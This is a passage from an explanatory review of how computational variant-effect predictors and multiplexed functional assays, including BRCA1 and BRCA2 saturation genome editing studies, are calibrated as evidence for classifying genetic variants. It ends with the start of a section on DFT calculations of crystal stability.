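| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 | 98.1% |

A variant with a 4.41% prior probability of being pathogenic has prior odds of 0.0441/0.9559 = 0.0461. If its only evidence is one moderate piece, multiplying the odds by 5.79 gives posterior odds of 0.267, which is a probability of 0.267/1.267, or about 21%.

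In the points version, a geneticist adds up the points, counting benign evidence as negative. A total of 0 to 5 leaves the variant uncertain, 6 to 9 makes it likely pathogenic, and 10 or more makes it pathogenic. Six points raise the probability that the variant is pathogenic to about 90%, whether the prior is 10% or 4.41%. This means multiplying the odds by about 81 with the 10% prior and by about 194 with the 4.41% prior, because the lower prior starts further from 90%.

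### Calibrating a program's scores

Pejaver and colleagues determined what strength of evidence to assign to different scores from 13 programs. They did this for ClinGen, a consortium that maintains amendments to the 2015 rules and is funded mostly by the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

They began with missense variants that laboratories had classified in ClinVar by December 2019 and kept those with a population frequency below 1% in genes with at least one known pathogenic variant. They dropped uncertain variants, conflicting classifications, entries without review details and any variant they knew to be in a program's training data. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes. Nearly half were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a far higher share than among the variants people carry.

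To estimate the true share, they took 363,894 rare missense variants in disease genes from gnomAD, a catalogue of variants found in the general population. Their method needs no classifications for these variants. An algorithm repeatedly picks a known pathogenic variant at random, finds the most similar variant in the gnomAD set, removes that variant and records how similar the two were. The matches stay close while the set still contains pathogenic variants, then suddenly get worse once those run out. This happened after the algorithm had removed 4.41% of the set, and they used that share as the prior.

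For each score that a program had given, they then looked at the variants with nearby scores. They widened this window until it held at least 100 ClinVar variants and 3% of the gnomAD variants, with smaller minimums at the ends of the scale. The share of pathogenic variants in the window would be a good estimate of the chance that a variant with that score is pathogenic, if ClinVar had a realistic mixture. To correct for the mixture, Pejaver and colleagues gave extra weight to the benign variants, so that each counted as about 20. In a window with 85 pathogenic and 15 benign variants, the corrected chance is

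85 / (85 + 15 × 20) = 22%,

compared with 85% before the correction. That is just above the 21.1% needed for moderate evidence.

The window avoids the averaging problem that affects AlphaMissense's own cut-offs. Pejaver and colleagues also tried calculating one likelihood ratio for all variants above a threshold, but rejected this method because variants with extreme scores inflate the ratio assigned to borderline ones.

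Chance also affects the likelihood ratio calculated from a window of 100 variants. Another sample might contain 79 pathogenic variants and 21 benign ones, giving a likelihood ratio of about 4.0, well short of moderate. To account for this, Pejaver and colleagues resampled the ClinVar variants 10,000 times and recalculated the likelihood ratio at each score. They then used a cautious one-sided 95% bound instead of the best estimate. The threshold for moderate evidence is the lowest score at which the bound is at least 5.79 and remains so at every higher score, a test the 85-to-15 window would probably fail.

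They set the benign thresholds in the same way from the other end of the scale. A score between the lowest pathogenic threshold and the highest benign one is indeterminate and is not evidence in either direction. For most of the programs, 26% to 50% of the gnomAD variants had an indeterminate score or no score.

Scores from four programs (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could count as strong evidence for pathogenicity. Pejaver and colleagues tested the thresholds on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar during 2020. In the score intervals rated as strong evidence, the likelihood ratios ranged from 39 to 57, above the required 33.5. The test is useful because seven of the paper's authors had helped develop some of the programs. But the new classifications came from the same archive as those used for calibration, and the calibration assumes that computer predictions had played no major part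 in them.

Pejaver and colleagues checked the developers' own cut-offs for SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, which laboratories used widely. None reached even supporting evidence for pathogenicity. CADD's cut-off for a damaging variant was 20, and 65% of the gnomAD variants scored above it. According to the calibration, a score of 20 is evidence that a variant is benign.

Pejaver and colleagues say that a laboratory using the thresholds should choose one program before it sees any scores, because picking the strongest of several scores would overstate the evidence. It should also avoid counting the same fact twice. Some programs already consider whether a variant lies in an important part of the protein, which is also the basis for PM1, so PP3 and PM1 together may count for no more than one strong piece of evidence. *P-KNN*, a 2025 preprint, proposes calibrating several programs jointly so that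 laboratories would no longer have to commit to one.

### Thresholds for AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY

Bergquist and colleagues applied the same method and data to newer programs, which they chose partly for their results in CAGI, a prediction contest. The table gives their intervals, with REVEL for comparison. VARITY_R is the version of VARITY trained only on rare variants. The three-point intervals are for the forthcoming revision of the rules, since the 2015 version has no grade between moderate and strong.

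| Evidence | Points | AlphaMissense | ESM1b | VARITY_R | REVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, pathogenic | +4 | 0.990 and above | −24.0 and below | 0.965 and above | 0.932 and above |
| | +3 | 0.972 to 0.989 | −23.9 to −14.0 | 0.915 to 0.964 | 0.879 to 0.931 |
| Moderate, pathogenic | +2 | 0.906 to 0.971 | −13.9 to −12.2 | 0.842 to 0.914 | 0.773 to 0.878 |
| Supporting, pathogenic | +1 | 0.792 to 0.905 | −12.1 to −10.7 | 0.675 to 0.841 | 0.644 to 0.772 |
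| Indeterminate | 0 | 0.170 to 0.791 | −10.6 to −6.4 | 0.252 to 0.674 | 0.291 to 0.643 |
| Supporting, benign | −1 | 0.100 to 0.169 | −6.3 to −3.2 | 0.117 to 0.251 | 0.184 to 0.290 |
| Moderate, benign | −2 | 0.071 to 0.099 | −3.1 to 8.7 | 0.064 to 0.116 | 0.053 to 0.183 |
| | −3 | 0.070 and below | 8.8 and above | 0.037 to 0.063 | 0.017 to 0.052 |
| Strong, benign | −4 | not reached | not reached | 0.036 and below | 0.016 and below |

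Google DeepMind's two cut-offs for AlphaMissense, 0.34 and 0.564, both fall inside the model's indeterminate interval. The developers label a variant that scores 0.6 "likely pathogenic", but that score adds nothing to its clinical classification. The cut-off that ESM1b's developers recommend, −7.5, is also indeterminate.

On the 2020 ClinVar variants, AlphaMissense and VARITY_R had higher likelihood ratios in the strong interval than the four older programs. Bergquist and colleagues caution that few variants scored that high, so the difference may be due to chance. No variant in that set had an ESM1b score as low as −24.0, so ESM1b's strong interval remains untested. AlphaMissense put 12.5% of the gnomAD variants in one of its pathogenic intervals, slightly less than REVEL's 13.3%. This could reflect a low rate of false alarms, or it could be a by-product of training AlphaMissense to treat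 gnomAD variants as harmless. Overall, Bergquist and colleagues found that the newer programs were at best a modest improvement on the older ones.

They also tried to calibrate EVE, another recent program, but decided against recommending thresholds for it. EVE had scores for only some of the genes, so about half of the benign variants had no score, and the genes without scores had an unusual balance of pathogenic and benign variants.

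### How many variants one patient's genome flags

After the 2022 recommendations came out, some users worried that the programs would label too many variants as strong evidence. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*. They ran the four recommended programs on the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The median person had 75.5 rare missense variants in disease genes:

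| Evidence from the score | Median number of variants per person, depending on the program |
|---|---|
| Strong, pathogenic | 1 |
| Moderate, pathogenic | 3 to 5 |
| Supporting, pathogenic | 3 to 5 |
| Indeterminate | 17.5 to 19 |
| Any benign evidence | 41 to 49 |

This reduction helps a geneticist decide which variants to examine first, but it is not a diagnosis, because many people carry a harmful variant without being ill from it. Moderate and strong scores were more common in genes for recessive diseases, which usually develop only when both copies of the gene are faulty. Among the strong-scoring variants already in ClinVar, laboratories had classified 12% to 29% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 7% to 10% as benign or likely benign. The rest had uncertain or conflicting classifications.

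The thresholds apply only to genes in which missense variants are known to cause disease. Stenton and colleagues estimate that the prior probability of a variant being pathogenic is about 1% across all genes. At that prior, even if a strong score still had a likelihood ratio of 33.5, the variant would have a 25% chance of being pathogenic, compared with 61% in disease genes.

### Why a score alone cannot make a variant pathogenic

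A strong score is worth four points, and a variant needs six to be classified as "likely pathogenic". Stenton and colleagues note that a variant with one strong line of computational evidence and nothing else therefore remains of uncertain significance. To reclassify it, a geneticist needs at least two more points from other evidence. PM1 cannot supply them because its combined total with PP3 is capped. Very strong evidence for pathogenicity would have been enough on its own, but no program in either calibration reached that level.

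The safeguard is much weaker in the benign direction. Pejaver and colleagues' interim advice lets a laboratory classify a variant as likely benign on a moderate BP4 score alone, and the points system requires only one negative point. Yet Bergquist and colleagues write that no single source of evidence except a high population frequency can currently settle a variant's role in disease.

The reason is that the base rate for a rare missense variant, a 4.41% chance of being pathogenic, already falls within the 1% to 10% range that corresponds to "likely benign". A supporting benign score lowers the chance to 1.9%. Classifying the variant as likely benign on that score alone is defensible if it was found incidentally in a healthy person. But if a patient's symptoms match the gene, the starting chance could be much higher, and a laboratory that set the variant aside because of one score might miss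 the cause of the illness.

### One threshold for all genes, or one for each

Pejaver and colleagues pooled variants across genes because most genes have too few classified variants to calibrate separately. A pooled threshold can be right on average but wrong for a particular gene. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) describes a gene-by-gene check of REVEL and BayesDel in 3,668 disease genes. Only about 10% of the score intervals contained enough classified variants to test. Of those, about 70% had more wrong predictions than their official evidence strength allows. About 22% of the uncertain ClinVar missense variants in these genes fell in the failing intervals.

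The 70% figure comes from the genes with the most data and may not hold for the rest, but it is too high to dismiss. The critics do not want to go back to the old rules. In the Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration*, Tejura, who worked on the study, calls ClinGen's calibration "a massive step forward".

In *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) replace the genome-wide prior with a separate estimate for each of 648 genes. These estimates range from almost 0 to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. A variant with a likelihood ratio of 5.79 has a 21% chance of being pathogenic under the genome-wide prior, but a 73% chance in a gene with a prior of 32.2% and under 6% in one with a prior of 1%.

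A single gene rarely has enough variants for the sliding window, so Chen and colleagues tried 11 ways of fitting a curve to the scores, many of which need less data, and used simulations to choose the best one for each gene. This worked for at least one program in 132 genes. These are only 3.1% of disease genes, but they are heavily tested and have a median of 565 uncertain missense variants each, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene. The improvement was large for REVEL in MSH2, a gene linked to hereditary bowel cancer. With gene-specific thresholds, 93% of the variants of known class received evidence in the right direction, compared with 53% under the genome-wide thresholds.

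For another 2,637 genes, they pooled variants from protein domains in which a program's scores have a similar distribution. Even within one gene, a single threshold may not suit every domain. The collagen gene COL12A1, for example, has fibronectin domains, whose REVEL scores tend to be low, and collagen domains, whose scores tend to be high. In the group that contains the collagen domains, the new thresholds cut the number of possible variants with no evidence from 7,707 to 1,445.

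Most of these comparisons use ClinVar variants, which geneticists had often classified with the help of prediction programs. For a cleaner test, Chen and colleagues took variants that expert panels had assessed and kept only those with enough evidence to be classified without the predictions. With REVEL, gene-specific thresholds agreed with these classifications at least as often as genome-wide ones in 12 of 16 genes. Domain-level thresholds did better than genome-wide ones in only 7 of 14, and Chen and colleagues describe the two as comparable overall.

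With REVEL, the domain-level method also lowered the share of known pathogenic variants that received pathogenic evidence by 11.4 percentage points and raised the share that received benign evidence by 3.2 points. A diagnostic laboratory would want a good reason to accept both changes. The case for separate thresholds is fairly strong for the 132 genes with enough data, but still unsettled for the others.

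Pejaver and Bergquist both helped write the new preprint, and the 2022 recommendations already allowed gene-specific thresholds where the data support them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how small a group of variants can be before its threshold becomes unreliable. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, a 2025 preprint, proposes calibrating scores for individual residues.

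### The revised classification standard

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are preparing a new edition of the rules, SVC v4.0, which keeps the five classes and makes the points system official. In February 2026 ACMG listed the revision as still in development and expected to release it soon. In June ClinGen was offering a calculator for the draft with a warning against clinical use. In August ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a format for storing the new classifications, was also a draft, and laboratories were still using the 2015 rules with ClinGen's amendments.

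Teaching materials from 2026 differ on where the benign class begins. Laner puts it at −4 points, while Mayo Clinic (2026) puts it at −6. The draft appears to use −4, since a variant with that total counts as benign in the pilot that Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*.

In that pilot, specialists from clinical laboratories classified 30 variants under the draft rules, with about 26 classifications per variant. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the specialists agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. They all had the same evidence, so their agreement shows that they could apply the rules consistently, but not that their classifications were correct.

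Two of the missense variants in the pilot had only predictive evidence. One reached eight points, and all 25 specialists who classified it called it likely pathogenic. Biesecker and colleagues do not list the predictions behind those points. No calibrated missense program gives more than four, so the total presumably includes other kinds of predictive evidence. The other had one negative point. All 26 specialists followed the rules and called it likely benign, but 42% said they disagreed with that classification.

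## Measuring thousands of variants at once in the laboratory

A laboratory test of the altered protein can supply the points that a missense variant still needs after a strong computational score. The 2015 rules code the result as PS3 if the variant damages the protein's function and BS3 if it does not. Either code can be worth up to four points. Laboratories used to test a handful of variants at a time, usually ones already found in patients. A multiplexed assay of variant effect (MAVE) tests thousands in a single experiment, including variants that nobody has yet seen in a patient.

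### From a library of variants to a score

Researchers begin by making a library, a mixture of DNA molecules that each carry one variant of the gene. They put the library into millions of cells, aiming for one variant per cell, and then apply a selection, which is any condition that makes a cell's fate depend on whether the protein works. If the cells need the protein to live, for example, those with a broken version die out. The researchers sequence the DNA of the whole population before and after the selection, count how often each variant appears and calculate

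score = log₂(frequency after / frequency before).

A variant scores −2 if it falls from 40 to 10 in every 100,000 sequences, and 0 if its share stays the same. Researchers can grow all the variants together because each one's sequence identifies it.

*A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (2026) uses VAMP-seq, which selects cells by brightness rather than survival. Researchers attach a fluorescent protein to each variant protein and then sort the cells. Dim cells contain little of the protein, often because the variant makes it unstable.

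In deep mutational scanning, researchers usually test variants in an added copy of a protein's coding sequence, or in the protein alone. *Linking genome variants to disease* traces the method to 2010, when Fowler and colleagues tested more than 600,000 variants of a small protein module, the WW domain, by displaying them on the surface of viruses. The method can cover every possible amino-acid replacement. However, an added copy normally lacks introns, the stretches that a cell cuts out of a gene's RNA before joining the remaining pieces. A variant that disrupts this process, called splicing, can therefore look harmless.

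Saturation genome editing avoids that problem by changing the cell's own gene. The enzyme Cas9 cuts the gene at a chosen place, and the cell repairs the cut by copying a DNA molecule from the library. The variant ends up among the gene's normal introns and control sequences, so the experiment detects damage to splicing as well as to the protein.

### The BRCA1 experiment

The best-known early example is *Accurate classification of BRCA1 variants with saturation genome editing* (Findlay, Daza and colleagues, 2018). BRCA1 is a gene that helps cells repair broken DNA, and inherited variants that disable it raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The study used HAP1 cells, a human line that has only one copy of each chromosome and dies without BRCA1. A cell with a second, healthy copy of the gene could survive a damaging variant, and the experiment would not detect the damage.

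The researchers edited 13 exons, which encode the two parts of the protein that contain all 21 missense variants an expert panel had found to be pathogenic. Each experiment covered one exon and used 20 million cells, which they sampled 5 and 11 days after editing. Every template also carried a fixed change that did not alter the protein. This change made Cas9 less likely to cut the gene again and let the software distinguish real edits from sequencing errors.

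The raw score was the log ratio of a variant's frequency on day 11 to its frequency in the library. Findlay and colleagues corrected it for the variant's position, because edits succeed more often at some positions than at others. They then rescaled the scores so that different exons could be compared. For this they used nonsense variants, which cut the protein short, and silent variants, which leave its amino acids unchanged, because both have predictable effects.

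This gave scores for 3,893 single-letter variants, 96.5% of all those possible in the edited regions. The scores fell into two clusters. All 138 nonsense variants scored below −1.25, and 98.7% of the silent variants away from splice sites scored above that. Findlay and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each cluster and estimated the probability that a variant belonged to the low-scoring one. They called a variant non-functional if that probability was above 99% and functional if it was below 1%. The other 6.4% of variants fell in between.

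The results agreed well with firm classifications in ClinVar:

| ClinVar class | Non-functional | Intermediate | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic (169 variants) | 162 | 5 | 2 |
| Benign (22 variants) | 1 | 1 | 20 |

This somewhat overstates the assay's accuracy, because the comparison includes not only missense variants but also kinds that are much easier to classify correctly, such as nonsense variants. Only 46 missense variants had a firm classification. Some support also comes from outside ClinVar, in a database of women who had reached 70 without breast or ovarian cancer. It contained 39 of the tested variants, and only one of those was non-functional in the assay.

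Of the 256 variants that ClinVar listed as uncertain, 64 (25%) were non-functional. Laboratories had submitted conflicting classifications for another 122 variants, and 60 of those were non-functional. The assay gave a clear functional result for 91.3% of these 378 variants.

Editing the gene itself revealed variants that affect RNA. Twelve silent variants were non-functional, and they typically cut the amount of BRCA1 RNA by a factor of about five, probably by disrupting splicing. A program that scores amino-acid replacements can't score silent variants, because they leave the amino acid unchanged. About 11% of the non-functional missense variants also reduced the RNA at least fourfold, so the amino-acid change may not be what makes them harmful.

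### How many points an assay's result is worth

Before a geneticist can use an assay's results, somebody has to show that the assay separates known pathogenic variants from known benign ones. Brnich and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, set out ClinGen's method, which expresses the result as "odds of pathogenicity", or OddsPath. *Refinement of the assignment to the ACMG/AMP BS3 and PS3 criteria* gives the formula:

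OddsPath = [*P*₂ × (1 − *P*₁)] / [(1 − *P*₂) × *P*₁],

where *P*₁ is the share of pathogenic variants among all the controls, and *P*₂ is their share among the controls that score abnormal. Suppose there are 20 pathogenic and 20 benign controls, and 19 of the pathogenic ones and 1 of the benign ones score abnormal. Then *P*₁ is 0.5, *P*₂ is 19/20 = 0.95, and

OddsPath = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5) = 19.

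This is an ordinary likelihood ratio. An abnormal score is 19 times as common among pathogenic controls (95%) as among benign ones (5%). The ratio just passes the threshold of 18.7 for strong evidence. If one more benign control had scored abnormal, the OddsPath would have been 9.5, which is only moderate evidence.

If no benign control scores abnormal, *P*₂ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary benign variant to the abnormal group when calculating *P*₂. The OddsPath of a perfect assay then equals its number of benign controls, so an assay with few controls cannot provide strong evidence however well it performs. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* describes one that made no mistakes on 23 controls and still qualified only as moderate. *Saturation-scale functional evidence supports clinical variant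 interpretation in Lynch syndrome* had enough controls for an assay of MSH2:

| Assay | Pathogenic controls | Benign controls | Controls with the wrong result | OddsPath | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 binding to its partner UbcH5a | 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Moderate |
| BRCA2 binding to its partner PALB2 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Moderate |
| Worked example above | 20 | 20 | 2 | 19 | Strong |
| MSH2 deep mutational scan | 22 | 26 | 0 (1 intermediate) | 24.9 | Strong |

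Benign controls are often scarcer than pathogenic ones. The formula gives an OddsPath of only about 21 in the ClinVar comparison for BRCA1, despite the 169 pathogenic controls, because one of the 22 benign variants scored non-functional.

The choice of controls matters as well as their number. The MSH2 study used only controls that geneticists could classify without functional evidence, because otherwise it might have tested the assay against the results of similar assays. *Validating data from Multiplex Assays of Variant Effect*, a 2025 survey of clinical scientists in Britain's National Health Service, adds that an assay needs testing on each type of variant that causes the disease. Success on nonsense variants is weak evidence that an assay works on missense variants.

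The threshold of 18.7 also assumes a 10% prior. If assays had to meet the stricter threshold of 33.5 used for computational scores, the worked example would count as moderate evidence, and a perfect assay would need 34 benign controls to count as strong. Evidence labelled "strong" can therefore be weaker when it comes from an assay than when it comes from a program.

### Calibrating each variant separately

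Like any single cut-off, OddsPath gives borderline and extreme scores the same grade. Newer methods calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each variant. *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification* (2025) cites a study of the gene HMBS that did this and assigned moderate evidence to some variants and supporting evidence to others.

VarCall, the program used in a large study of BRCA2, automates the process. It treats nonsense variants as pathogenic and silent variants with no expected effect on splicing as benign, and uses their scores to model the damaged and normal groups. After adjusting for position in the gene and differences between batches, it estimates the probability that each remaining variant belongs to the damaged group. With the BRCA2 study's prior of 20%, a score 100 times as likely in the damaged group as in the normal one gives a probability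 of about 96%. Fixed thresholds then convert the probabilities into the usual grades of evidence.

This largely removes the shortage of classified controls, since any gene has plenty of possible nonsense and silent variants. But it means that the probability is the probability of loss of function. Researchers still need patients, or variants classified from patient data, to show that loss of function in the assay leads to disease.

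### Two studies of BRCA2

BRCA2 is another DNA-repair gene in which damaging variants raise the risk of cancer. In January 2025, two groups published saturation genome editing studies of its exons 15 to 26. These exons encode the part of the protein that binds DNA, and they contain all the established pathogenic missense variants in BRCA2.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Functional evaluation and clinical classification of BRCA2 variants*, edited HAP1 cells and scored 6,959 of the 6,960 possible single-letter variants with VarCall. Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Saturation genome editing-based clinical classification of BRCA2 variants*, edited a "humanized" line of mouse embryonic stem cells and scored 6,551. Of the 1,282 missense variants in the second study that ClinVar listed as uncertain, 77.2% scored benign and 20.4% scored pathogenic.

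Huang and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity above 99% on 541 ClinVar standards. On the 70 missense standards, the assay put 31 of 33 pathogenic variants and 2 of 37 benign ones in a pathogenic category. The OddsPath formula gives about 110 for the full set but about 17 for the missense variants, just below the threshold for strong evidence. If only the variants graded as strong evidence count as abnormal, the missense figure rises to about 31.

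When most variants are benign, an error rate of about 5% on benign variants can produce many false positives. The assay put 611 of the 4,583 missense variants in one of its pathogenic categories. If roughly 4,000 of the variants were benign and the assay misclassified 5% of them as pathogenic, about 200 of the 611 would be false positives.

Comparisons of women with and without breast cancer provide a test that does not depend on ClinVar. The odds ratio compares how common a group of variants is in the two sets of women, and a value of 1 means no difference:

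| BRCA2 variants | Women sent for genetic testing, compared with a reference population | Population-based studies |
|---|---|---|
| Missense, strong pathogenic evidence | 4.45 | 2.49 |
| The same, with a probability of at least 99% | 5.38 | 4.19 |
| Nonsense | 5.65 | 6.16 |
| Missense, strong benign evidence | 0.78 | 1.02 |

The benign results hold up well. The pathogenic results are convincing for 299 of the 502 missense variants with strong evidence, those whose assay results are most certain. The evidence for the other 203 is unclear. In the population-based studies, which included about as many women with breast cancer as without, 14 women in each group carried one of these 203 variants, so there was no visible excess risk. Among women sent for testing, the same variants had an odds ratio of about 3. Twenty-eight carriers are too few to settle the question, but a laboratory would be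 wise to distinguish a probability of 99% from one that only just counts as strong evidence.

### How many uncertain variants the results settle

Huang and colleagues combined their results with other evidence under the rules of ClinGen's expert panel for BRCA1 and BRCA2, which let them classify 91% of all variants. Among the missense variants, they classified 261 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 3,786 as benign or likely benign, and 536 remained uncertain.

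The number of pathogenic classifications is much lower than 611 partly because functional evidence counts for at most four points. Huang and colleagues say they capped it in both directions so that it could not classify a variant alone. The cap does not prevent this on the benign side, because a strong benign result is worth −4 points and a variant needs only −2 to be classified as likely benign under the panel's rules. In one hospital's records, eight patients carried a variant, c.7814G>A, that is now classified as likely benign based on the two assays alone.

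Those records come from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2*, found 88 of the tested variants among its patients. Where the two studies agreed, they used the assay results to reclassify 27 of 29 uncertain variants, 24 as likely benign and 3 as likely pathogenic. One of the three, c.8069T>A, came from a woman who developed breast cancer at 35 and whose sister and aunt also had it. The variant scored exactly six points, four from the assays, one from a computational score and one for being rare in the population. All three kinds of evidence came from bulk data. The total did not include her family history, which fits the result.

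The effects have already reached more than 4,200 patients, according to *From Research to Reclass*, a statement by Ambry Genetics, a testing company that took part in Huang and colleagues' study. The company says it has downgraded 521 BRCA2 variants, most of them from uncertain to likely benign.

### Where the two BRCA2 studies disagree

The two studies tested the same gene by nearly the same method, so how often they agree is a good measure of how far to trust either one. Hu, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Combining multiplexed assays of variant effect for enhanced BRCA2 variant classification*, found conflicting functional results for 1,041 of the 6,383 variants included in both studies, or 16.3%. Shin and colleagues, who matched the data slightly differently, found conflicts for 16.9%.

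Each assay is sometimes wrong. The nonsense variant c.8991T>G, which nine of the Seoul patients carried, is pathogenic under the panel's rules. It scored strongly pathogenic in the human cells but strongly benign in the mouse cells. The splice variant c.9117+1G>A is also pathogenic, but only the mouse cells gave the right result. Among the 13 conflicting variants in the hospital's records, the human-cell results clearly contradicted the clinical classification for two and the mouse-cell results for three, a negligible difference.

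Shin and colleagues recommend giving a variant no functional points when the studies conflict. Hu and colleagues, who include members of both original teams, instead merged the raw data and analyzed it with VarCall. This let them classify 92.8% of the variants, compared with 12.2% without functional evidence. For missense variants, the figures were 90.3% and 2.8%. They classified 805 of the 1,041 variants on which the studies conflicted.

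In Hu and colleagues' main test, the merged model put all but one of 158 missense standards in the right category. But that test provides little evidence about the conflicting variants, because it used only variants that all six models being compared could score, and one of the six was restricted to variants on which the original studies agreed. The merged model also did best on larger sets of standards, though it contradicted 45 known results, and they left those variants as uncertain. Averaging two noisy measurements is sensible when the noise is random. But if a variant really behaves differently in the two kinds of cell, the average is hard to interpret, and Shin and colleagues' rule is safer for a patient.

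### Testing predictors against assays

Assays also provide data for testing programs that predict variant effects. Unlike many ClinVar classifications, the measurements are made without using those programs, and they cover variants that nobody has classified. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, collects deep mutational scans for this purpose.

*Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025) compared 97 predictors on scans of 36 human proteins. Predictors that matched the scans well also tended to separate pathogenic variants from benign ones well. This makes the scans a reasonable way to choose between predictors, including for genes with few classified variants.

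Predictors and assays agree only moderately, however. *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.43 between them, compared with 0.84 between different predictors. Predictors agree with each other partly because they share evolutionary data. But different assays of the same protein correlate at only 0.61 on average, so some of their disagreement with predictors comes from the assays themselves.

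For BRCA2, the assay's advantage over prediction programs depended on the test data. On 70 missense variants from ClinVar, AlphaMissense had an AUROC of 0.974 and the older program BayesDel 0.96, about the same as the assay's 0.977. On 417 variants whose effect on DNA repair had been measured in a separate experiment, the assay scored 0.976, while AlphaMissense fell to 0.925 and BayesDel to 0.861. The second test favours the assay, since both experiments measure whether BRCA2 works in cells. Even so, the ClinVar results alone would have made the assay seem hardly worth doing.

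Huang and colleagues also tested AlphaMissense's own cut-off for "likely pathogenic" against the assay. It correctly flagged 74% of the damaging missense variants and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Because harmless variants far outnumbered damaging ones, only about 42% of the flagged variants were damaging.

### What an assay can miss

An assay measures one function in one kind of cell, so it may miss variants that cause disease in another way. *Mapping the Functional Landscape of KCNQ1 to Define Ion Channel Mechanisms* studied an ion channel gene whose variants can disturb heart rhythm. The researchers combined four sets of measurements on 10,316 variants, covering the amount of protein and how well the channel worked, with and without a normal copy of the gene. Of 191 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants, 109 fell into a "dominant negative" group, in which the faulty protein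 interferes with the normal one. Experiments in cells with a single copy of the gene, such as HAP1 cells, cannot detect that interference.

Variants that only partly damage a protein are another difficulty. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* argues that some variants leave the protein working poorly and raise cancer risk less than a nonsense variant does. A method that sorts variants into two groups has no category for them. Huang and colleagues found that variants with intermediate results in earlier, smaller experiments mostly scored benign in their assay. A woman with such a variant might be told that it is harmless when it carries a moderate risk.

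The choice of cell can matter even for a simple loss of function. *Yeast-based assays for the functional characterization of cancer-associated variants* cites a review of genes that correct copying errors in DNA, in which yeast experiments gave discordant results for 8 of 19 variants considered benign, compared with 1 of 18 in mammalian cells. Splicing also differs between tissues, so a variant that doesn't disrupt splicing in HAP1 cells could still disrupt it in the breast or ovary.

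Repeating an experiment gives similar but not identical scores. For one BRCA1 exon, Findlay and colleagues found that replicates had a correlation of 0.88 for function but only 0.61 for the amount of RNA. They discarded the RNA data for another exon because the replicates agreed poorly. This noise makes little difference to a variant deep inside one of the two clusters, but it can move a borderline variant across a threshold.

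### How much of the genome has been measured

Most of the data go into MaveDB, a public database. Rubin, Stone and colleagues (2025) report in *MaveDB 2024* that the database holds more than seven million variant effects. That total is hard to compare with the 71 million possible human missense variants because it can include repeated measurements of the same variant and variants in proteins from other species.

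The Atlas of Variant Effects Alliance, an international group of researchers, has matched part of the database to human reference sequences. *Mapping MAVE data for use in human genomics applications* (2024) reports that the Alliance processed about 2.5 million variants and matched 98.61% of them. The number processed equals about 3.5% of the 71 million missense variants, but the set covers a smaller share of them because it also includes other kinds of variant.

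Coverage is better for genes in which a diagnosis changes treatment, because researchers have concentrated on them. Woo, Casadei and colleagues (*Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS*, 2025) tested 8,818 single-letter variants and 2,097 small deletions in BARD1, a breast-cancer gene in which 98% of missense variants were uncertain. They measured RNA as well as cell survival, and found that 13% of the missense variants destroyed the gene's function.

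*A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* goes furthest, adding measurements of 62,215 variants in 10 genes and calibrating the evidence for 40 genes. The combined evidence could classify 12,135 of the 16,115 uncertain variants in the 40 genes (75%), while contradicting fewer than 1% of the known pathogenic and benign classifications in ClinVar. Of 90,530 missense variants in these genes that nobody had yet observed, 62% already have enough evidence to be classified when they first appear in a patient.

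## Calculating whether a predicted crystal is stable

Materials scientists check nearly every proposed crystal by calculation, because they have no equivalent of a multiplexed assay that would let them make thousands of crystals in one flask and count which ones survive. The calculation uses density functional theory (DFT) to estimate the crystal's energy, then compares it with the energies of the known substances that the crystal could turn into. This is a good way to shorten a list of candidates, but DFT's errors are often as large as the energy differences that determine whether a crystal counts as stable. The calculation also leaves out several things that determine whether anyone can make the crystal.

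### Energy above the hull

A DFT program calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. It moves the atoms along those forces until the forces almost vanish, a process called relaxation, and then calculates the final energy. Subtracting the energy of the same atoms as pure elements gives the formation energy, usually in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A negative value means the crystal releases energy when it forms from its elements.

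A crystal with a negative formation energy can still be unstable, because it may release more energy by turning into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom, and a model proposes a new compound, A₃B, at −0.20. The new compound could decompose:

A₃B → 2A + AB.

The four atoms on the left have a total energy of 4 × (−0.20) = −0.80 eV. On the right, the two atoms of pure A contribute zero and the two atoms of AB contribute 2 × (−0.50) = −1.00 eV. Decomposition releases the difference of 0.20 eV, and dividing by four atoms gives an energy above the hull of 0.05 eV per atom. On a graph of formation energy per atom against the share of B, the hull is like a string pulled tight underneath all the points. Between pure A and AB it is a straight line, which passes through −0.25 eV per atom at the composition of A₃B, 0.05 eV per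 atom below the candidate.

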